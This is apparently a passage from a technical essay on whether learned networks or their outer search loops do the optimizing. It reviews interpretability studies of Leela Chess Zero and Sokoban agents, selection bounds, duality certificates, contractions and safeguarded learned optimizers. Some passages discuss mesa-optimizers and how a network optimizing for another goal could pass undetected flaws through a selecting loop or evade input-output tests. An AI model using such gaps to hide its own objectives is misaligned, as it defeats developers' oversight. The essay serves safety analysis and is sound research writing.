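The second test was on *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the movement patterns of knights, bishops or rooks. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's destination. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

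For the third test, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal state. It predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The selection of puzzles favors high accuracy, because the researchers kept only the 22,500 of 900,000 that Leela solves and the weaker network doesn't. The tests also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't show that Leela compares several lines and chooses the best.

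*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe predicted the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, but still better than one trained on a random network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both.

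The mechanism varied a lot with the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight example. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any one head had little effect.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

This dependence on puzzle type fits the rival explanation that Leela has learned patterns spanning several moves. In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a critic of the look-ahead interpretation describes how a network could learn the knight sacrifice this way. It would first learn that a knight move to g6 often wins when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back and block the checkmate. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching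 that square would harm it as much as it would harm a network that looks ahead. The critic thinks a real look-ahead algorithm would also work for combinations that never appeared in training.

*Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* tests Leela for signs of calculation on 1,895 human-composed puzzles, each with only one winning move. Leela found the first move in just over half of them. If it did so by calculating the checkmate, its estimated chance of winning should be high in those puzzles, and longer combinations should be harder. Instead, the estimate was about 40% for the puzzles it solved and 30% for those it missed, regardless of length, and it solved longer puzzles more often than shorter ones.

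Jenner replies that these puzzles are probably too hard, so Leela often gets the first move right without knowing why it works. Puzzles that a weaker network can solve were discarded to avoid such lucky guesses. The comparison by length is also doubtful because, as the critic suspects, short compositions may have more surprising first moves. The critic concedes that the results are consistent with the network using a mixture of methods, mostly pattern recognition.

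The critic also proposes a cleaner experiment, which would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but remove one tactical pattern from the checkmate examples only. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it knows and recognize the checkmate at the end, while one that relies on patterns would miss it. Jenner expects the network to succeed if the pattern is narrow, but is unsure about a broad one. On this view, Leela falls somewhere in the middle of a continuous range between recognizing one arrangement of pieces and running a general algorithm.

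Whether the network runs a general search or relies on stored patterns matters mainly in unfamiliar situations, where only a general search would remain competent. Either way, the network takes future moves into account before the tree search begins, so a large gain from the tree search does not show that the network is not optimizing.

### Correct moves that the network overrides

Finding look-ahead inside a network is still not enough to predict its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a move from every layer of the same Leela network by switching off all later layers' contributions. Measuring playing strength at each layer gives something like an iteration curve within a single pass. Strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the full network.

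In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that met similar criteria and that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. They repeated the three tests from 2024 on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

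The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety, since the later layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test this, they *steered* the network by adding a fixed vector to its internal state just before the final layer, to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led it to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved.

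The result is good evidence that caution affects the output, but steering probably does more than uncover answers the network had already found. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer. Sandmann and colleagues don't have a precise account of how the weights implement the preference.

The training objective doesn't reward this caution on the forgotten puzzles. Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The policy presumably learned caution from ordinary games, where it usually helps, and carries it over to rare positions where it doesn't.

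In normal play, a long enough tree search finds the winning moves again, but it needs more simulations than it would if the policy came from the second-to-last layer. Some of the loop's work is therefore undoing a preference inside the network. Measuring only the Elo gain would count this work as the loop's contribution and miss that an earlier layer already favored the right move.

### Planning inside Sokoban networks

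In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a recurrent network to play the game without giving it a model of the game or any search code. The network solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute at the start.

The loop that provides this time only feeds the network the same first image several times and discards the moves the network chooses. It has no objective, keeps no score and adds no information, so all the extra computation that produces the gain happens in the network's hidden state. In this case, a gain from iteration is evidence that the network plans.

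Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read from the network's internal state at each square whether a box would leave that square and in which direction. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. Altering the plan inside the network changed what the agent did. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation.

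Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reported that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. The decoded plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at other times, and forcing six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent had learned to give itself extra iterations, so the number of steps it takes partly depends on its trained weights.

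A year later, much of the same group traced how the weights build a plan. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, certain channels of the hidden state each stand for a direction. High activation on a square means that a box there will go that way. The planning has several parts:

- The network activates squares next to boxes and targets, then extends these paths square by square.
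- Obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path and erases it, so that another route can replace it.
- Where two routes compete on a square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 path channels stored from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Strengthening the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The chess critic asks for this sort of generalization, and nobody has shown it for Leela.

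Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in pursuit of a goal. They were more hesitant in 2024, when they reported with low confidence that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later evidence makes it hard to dispute that the network plans, but it is less clear whether it meets the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The activations behave somewhat like estimates of value, but they don't include the penalty for each step. The agent prefers short routes only because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two paths. Part of what the network optimizes for therefore depends on the timing of its computation, so a search for a stored objective would miss it.

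### How much a selecting loop can supply

A loop that chooses among the network's proposals also has a limit that follows from arithmetic. Let p(a) be the probability that any one proposal is the answer a. The loop can return a only if it is among the n proposals, and the chance of that is at most n × p(a). Selection can therefore make an answer at most n times as likely, which narrows the possibilities by at most

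log₂ n bits.

For 1,000 proposals, the limit is 9.97 bits. (Best-of-n reaches about 8.5 on average, by the KL formula.)

A plan with 100 steps and four options at each step takes 200 bits to specify. Selecting from 1,000 plans supplies about 10 bits, enough to fix five of the steps, and the other 190 or so come from the network. Selection alone would need about 10^60 proposals to supply all 200. The loop may still raise the success rate from nearly zero to nearly 100%, so the gain from iteration can be very large even when the network has determined 95% of the plan.

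The limit grows when a loop builds on its selections. An evolutionary search that runs for 100 rounds and chooses from 1,000 programs in each could supply up to about 1,000 bits, although the network writes the candidates in every round. In chess, the rules determine all the legal moves. A typical position has about 30, so choosing one takes only about 5 bits, and a tree search that runs long enough can override the network completely. The limit doesn't apply to gradient descent, which computes a change to the answer instead of picking from a list.

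The number of bits matters less than what the score measures. One bit is enough to choose a safe plan over an unsafe one if the safe plan scores higher. Suppose a network writes programs, 20% of which contain a security flaw that the tests don't check for. If the flaw is unrelated to passing the tests, 20% of the selected programs will have it, whether the loop chooses from ten candidates or a million. If flawed programs tend to pass more tests, selection makes the flaw more common.

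Even a score that detects the flaw helps only if some candidate lacks it. If 99.999% of programs have the flaw, all 1,000 candidates will have it in about 99 runs out of 100. A loop that only selects among proposals therefore cannot remove a flaw that they all share or that its score does not detect, and a network that optimizes for some other goal could express that goal through either kind of flaw.

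### Networks too small to search

One reply is to use a network too small or too shallow to search. The network could then contribute only stored knowledge, and a large gain from the loop would show that the search happens in the loop's readable code. This is clearly right in the extreme case of SoftDist, the formula that replaced a network in the travelling salesman experiments. SoftDist has only one adjustable parameter, so a search inside it is not a concern.

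Being small doesn't show that an ordinary network isn't optimizing. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, about 1.2% as many as Leela's, and applies nine layers in sequence before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influences behavior in a network without recurrence.

For the reply to work, a developer would need an upper limit on how many steps the network can compute in sequence, and an argument that any useful search takes more. Opaque serial depth can provide the limit, but the argument is much harder to make because a network can search many branches in parallel, as the Sokoban network does when it extends all its paths at once. Proving that the network can't solve the whole problem would not be enough, since it could still look two or three moves ahead.

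The limit also has to cover the whole run, because each call in a loop adds depth if it passes to the next call either a hidden state or answers that the network could use to store intermediate results.

Even a successful argument of this kind would rule out only search by the network. Training can still give a shallow network a preference, such as the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right, that affects every answer it gives the loop.

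## What mathematical guarantees can and cannot certify

A proof can sometimes limit the effect of such a preference without anyone looking inside the network. Some proofs show that an answer is close to the best possible one. Others show that a loop reaches the same final answer whatever starting point the network gives it. Neither kind shows which part of the system found the answer, but if the starting point doesn't affect the answer, what the network computed matters less.

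### Certifying an answer

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts of power for an hour. Plant A charges $20 per megawatt and can supply at most 60. Plant B charges $50 and can supply all 100. A neural network outputs a plan to take 55 from A and 45 from B, which costs $3,350.

To find out how good this plan is, one can look for a lower bound on the cost of every plan. If a and b are the amounts from A and B, then

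20a + 50b ≥ 48(a + b) − 28a ≥ 48 × 100 − 28 × 60 = 3,120.

No plan can cost less than $3,120, so the network's plan is at most $230 too expensive. This $230 difference is the *duality gap*, and the numbers 48 and 28 are a *dual solution*. A better dual solution gives a tighter bound. With 50 and 30, the bound is $3,200, which is the true minimum. Anyone can check these bounds by arithmetic, and they hold whether the plan and the dual solution came from a solver, a network or a guess.

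*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) applies this idea to models of the European power grid. One network predicts the plan and another predicts the dual solution. Ordinary code adjusts both predictions to satisfy the constraints and calculates the gap. If the gap is within a chosen tolerance, the system returns the plan. Otherwise, a classical solver finds the optimum.

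On the largest grid, the solver alone took 711 seconds for 240,000 cases, and the networks took 0.64 seconds. With a tolerance of 2%, the combined system was about 1,113 times faster than the solver alone, so it must have spent almost no time running the solver. Nearly all the certified answers therefore came from a single forward pass, although the certificates would be just as valid for answers from the solver.

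The division of work also depends on the tolerance. On the smallest grid, networks trained for a 1% tolerance made the system about 1,783 times faster at that tolerance but only 1.9 times faster at 0.5%. At the tighter tolerance, the solver did about half the work it would have done alone.

A duality gap certifies one answer at a time. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) look for the worst gap a trained network can have on any problem in a given set. Klamkin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks with average gaps under 1% can have worst-case gaps above 100%. *FOMTools* (2026) covers the worst answer a loop can give after K steps, over a set of problems and a set of permitted starting points. An analyst could include everything the network might propose in the set of starting points, but the calculation is NP-hard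 in general, so it may take too long on large problems.

### Loops that forget where they started

Let T(z) be the answer after one step from z. The loop is a *contraction* if some number β below 1 satisfies

‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

for every pair of answers x and y. Two runs that start a distance D apart are then at most β^t × D apart after t steps. Only one answer can stay unchanged under T, and every run approaches it. Setting β^t × D equal to the largest error we will accept, ε, and solving for t gives

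t = log(D/ε) / log(1/β).

If β is 0.9, reducing an error from 100 to 0.01 takes at most 88 steps, and an initial error ten times larger adds only 22 steps to that bound. If β is 0.99, reducing the error from 100 to 0.01 takes at most 917 steps.

Gradient descent with a suitable step size is a contraction if the objective is *strongly convex* and its curvature is bounded above. This means that the objective curves upward everywhere by at least some μ > 0 and at most some L. The best fixed step size then gives a contraction factor of β = (L − μ)/(L + μ).

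The proof makes no assumptions about how the network chooses its starting point, so it holds even if the network picks the worst one it can find. The code only has to limit how far away the starting point can be and run enough steps. It can also check the result at the end. If one more step would move the answer by r, the remaining error is at most r/(1 − β). With β = 0.99, an answer that would move by only 0.01 could still be off by 1.

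If a network adjusts the answer at every step, its influence does not fade as the iteration continues. If each adjustment has size at most e, together they can shift the answer by up to e/(1 − β), which is 1 when e is 0.01 and β is 0.99.

When the update rule is itself a network, a proof of contraction is weaker evidence that the iterations compute the answer. The loop described earlier that gradually releases a precomputed answer is also a contraction, so the same proof applies to it.

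### How much a good starting point saves

Sambharya, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Warm-Start Fixed-Point Optimization Algorithms*, trained networks to supply starting points, or *warm starts*, for ordinary convex solvers. Training scored each start by the solver's result after a fixed number of steps. They prove bounds for three classes of loop:

- In a contraction, every start leads to the same answer.
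- In a *linearly convergent* loop, each step shrinks the distance to the nearest solution by a factor β. There may be many solutions, and the start can determine which one the loop reaches.
- An *averaged* loop mixes the old answer with an update that never moves two answers further apart. With equal parts of each, the proven limit on the next step's movement falls only as D/√(t + 1). Guaranteeing a 10,000-fold reduction this way takes a hundred million steps.

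The experiments show how much work the network saves. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach each tolerance on a quadratic problem with 20 unknowns and on controlling a small drone. The tolerance is how far one more step would move the answer. Both networks were trained with 60 solver steps.

| Tolerance | Quadratic, untrained start | Quadratic, learned start | Drone, untrained start | Drone, learned start |
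|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57 | 1 | 103 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 286 | 50 | 682 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 515 | 279 | 2,262 | 277 |
| 0.0001 | 744 | 509 | 9,958 | 5,681 |

On the quadratic problem, each tenfold gain in accuracy takes 229 steps, which corresponds to a β of about 0.99. From the second row on, the learned start saves about 235 steps at every tolerance, which matches the formula for a start roughly ten times closer to the solution. This saving is 83% of the steps at a tolerance of 0.01 but only 32% at 0.0001. The network's share of the work therefore depends on the tolerance, even when the network and the loop stay the same.

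A starting point that works well for a short solver run can work badly for a longer one. A drone network trained with 15 solver steps reached a tolerance of 0.01 in 79 steps, far fewer than the untrained starting point needed, but took 14,000 steps to reach 0.0001. The convergence guarantee still held, since it doesn't depend on how good the starting point is.

### Safeguards for learned steps

A network that takes the steps itself needs a different kind of protection. In Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, the network proposes a new answer y, and ordinary code measures how far a classical step would move it, ‖y − T(y)‖. The code accepts y if

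‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ α × m,

where α is below 1 and m is a reference value based on earlier progress. Otherwise it discards y and takes a classical step from the previous answer. Because m can lag behind the latest result, the network's answers may get worse for a few steps before they improve.

Heaton and colleagues prove that, for convex problems under some technical conditions, the distance to the set of solutions shrinks to zero. In their tests on data unlike the training data, some learned optimizers diverged without the safeguard and converged with it.

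In some of these tests, the safeguard rarely intervened. In one, which involved reconstructing a signal from a few measurements, it rejected proposals only at steps 2, 7 and 12. In a least-squares problem with non-negative unknowns, it never intervened, so the learned updates produced the whole answer. The classical step can therefore provide the guarantee without contributing to the answer. When a problem has several solutions, the theorem guarantees that the run approaches the set of solutions but doesn't specify which one, so the network can influence which solution is reached.

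*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) uses a gradient step as the fallback and proves convergence for strictly and strongly convex objectives, which have at most one minimum. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) uses a stricter rule, under which the program switches to the standard step size for the rest of the run after the first bad update.

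Safeguards can make it harder to measure what the network adds. In *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026), each learning-assisted method solved 9 to 30 more test problems than its classical version. The paper attributes the improvement to the combined effect of predictions, safeguards, restarts and other recovery procedures. A fair test of the predictions would keep all the recovery procedures and replace only the network.

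Convergence in the limit also says nothing about a run of 20 steps. Guarantees based on statistical learning theory, such as those in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024), hold with high probability for new problems from the same source as the training data. Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, object that such bounds still allow arbitrarily bad results on a particular problem. They learn only a step size and a momentum value for each step, plus a few shared settings, from ten training problems. A separate calculation then finds a number γ such that the error after K steps is at most

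γ × (initial distance)²

for every problem in a broad class. Training penalizes values of γ above a chosen target. The bound covers the whole sequence, so individual steps may make the answer worse.

With this design, there is no network to inspect during use. A 20-step run has 40 learned step sizes and momentum values, which people can read, like SoftDist's single parameter. The design also loses some performance if the worst case is much harder than the usual one. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) provides a single setting to adjust this trade-off, ranging from fitting the training problems to preparing for the worst case.

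### What near-ties leave open

A loop can meet its guarantee and still let the network choose among many answers. Suppose a company has ten deliveries and can assign each to one of two vans. For each delivery, one van costs a cent more than the other. If the loop accepts any plan within 10 cents of the cheapest, all 2^10 = 1,024 plans qualify. Specifying one plan takes 10 bits, and a loop that accepts the first qualifying plan leaves all 10 to the network.

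| Tolerance (cents) | Acceptable plans | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 5 | 638 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 56 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the tolerance from 10 cents to 5 removes less than one bit of uncertainty about the answer. A continuous answer can also be far from the best one when its objective value is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. If the objective is strongly convex with constant μ, the distance can be as large as √(2ε/μ). For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.14 when μ is 1 and 14 when μ is 0.0001.

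The simplest remedy is to tighten the tolerance further. In a contraction, each tenfold improvement takes a fixed number of extra steps, but in the power-grid system, halving the tolerance removed nearly all of the speedup on the smallest grid. Exact ties remain at any tolerance. If the company's cost estimates are wrong by several cents, the choice of plan at a one-cent tolerance has nothing to do with real costs.

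A tie-breaking rule that people can read can replace the network's choice among equally good answers. For a convex objective, adding (δ/2)‖x‖² favors small answers and makes the objective strongly convex, so it has only one optimum. Reducing δ distorts the original objective less but slows the loop. If the original curvature ranges from 0 to 1, reducing an error 10,000-fold takes about 4,600 steps with δ = 0.001 and 46,000 with δ = 0.0001. The tolerance must also be tight enough for the added term to affect the answer. With discrete plans, finding the preferred plan among the tied ones is a second optimization problem, which may be as hard as the first.

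Starting the loop at random also removes the network's influence on the choice. However, the loop must then run the steps that a warm start would save, and a loop that easily gets stuck may find no good answer at all. Choosing randomly among the network's own proposals takes less computation but removes much less of its influence, because the network still determines which plans can be chosen. Either way, the developers need to store the random numbers to reproduce a result.

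### Why input-output tests cannot locate the computation

Newton's method finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing x with (x + 2/x)/2. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. Suppose one system computes each number from the previous one, while in another, a network computes all three in a single pass and a program displays them one at a time. Both return the same answer at every step.

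A test that only supplies inputs and records answers cannot tell these two systems apart, because they have the same iteration curve, the same log of the stated objective and the same converged output. A similar pair exists for any loop with a fixed number of steps if the network is large enough, because its layers can carry out the steps in order and store each result. Changing the objective helps only if the experimenter can hide the new objective from the network.

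Convergence proofs have the same limitation. The layer-by-layer guarantee in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* covers layers that are all inside one network, even though it resembles a theorem about an outer loop.

Telling the systems apart requires further assumptions or a different kind of access, such as the ability to intervene on the state. If the experimenter changes 1.4167 to 3 before the last step, the first system returns 1.8333 and the second still returns 1.4142. A result of 1.8333 rules out simple playback, but it doesn't rule out a network that calculates the correct next step from any state and also works out the final answer internally.

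Another option is to assume a limit on the network's size or depth. If the network can't carry out all the steps in one pass, it can't have prepared the whole sequence. But the loop may take many more sequential steps than the answer requires. When gradient descent minimizes a quadratic objective centered at zero, each step multiplies the current estimate by the same matrix M. After 1,024 steps, the starting point has been multiplied by M^1024, which takes only ten squarings to compute. The argument therefore needs a proof that the problem has no such shortcut, and for many problems nobody has proved this without relying on unproven assumptions.

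Reading the code of a hand-written loop shows directly that it computes each answer from the one before. Finding out what the network did before the loop began requires other methods, such as the patching and probing experiments on Leela Chess Zero. But if the loop is a contraction and runs long enough, that earlier computation can affect the final answer only within the remaining error.

### Non-convex problems and learned objectives

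A dual solution gives a valid lower bound on the minimum, even for non-convex problems. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* calls this *weak duality*, and it always holds. Under *strong duality*, the best dual bound equals the minimum, which is usually true for convex problems but not in general. Suppose each machine costs $3 and makes two parts, and a customer needs one part. The company must buy a whole machine, so the minimum is $3, but the best dual bound is $1.50, as if half a machine were for sale. Even the optimal answer is $1.50 above the bound, so a large gap doesn't show that an answer is bad.

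Iterative methods generally aren't guaranteed to reach the same answer from every starting point. The function (x² − 1)² + 0.1x has a minimum near x = −1 and another near x = 1 that is higher by about 0.2. Gradient descent with small steps improves the objective at every step, but from x = 0.5 it ends at the worse minimum. Near each minimum the loop is a contraction, so starting points there all lead to that minimum. Which minimum the loop reaches depends on the valley it starts in, so a network that supplies the starting point determines the result.

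Warm starts can still save time on non-convex problems. In *Learned Preconditioning for a Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* (2026), they cut the number of refinement steps by 63% to 67% on four classes of test problem, two of them non-convex. We can't tell from the reduction in steps whether the network led the solver to a different minimum. The safeguard theorem of Heaton and colleagues assumes convexity, so it doesn't apply to non-convex problems. A modified safeguard could require the objective to fall at every step, but the loop could still stop at a poor local minimum.

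Guarantees for a learned objective apply only to the learned score. In the alloy example, with the additive limited to 10%, a loop could reach the fitted line's highest point from every start and prove that no other alloy scores higher, even though the alloy it finds has a true strength of 0. If the learned score is designed to be strongly convex, the converged output does not depend on the proposal network, but training still determines that output through the score.

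Some systems have no explicit learned objective. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) notes that several image-reconstruction methods build part of the objective into the learned update rule, which limits interpretability and theoretical analysis. Without an explicit objective, nobody can calculate a duality gap or check whether the loop's final answer minimizes what its designers intended.
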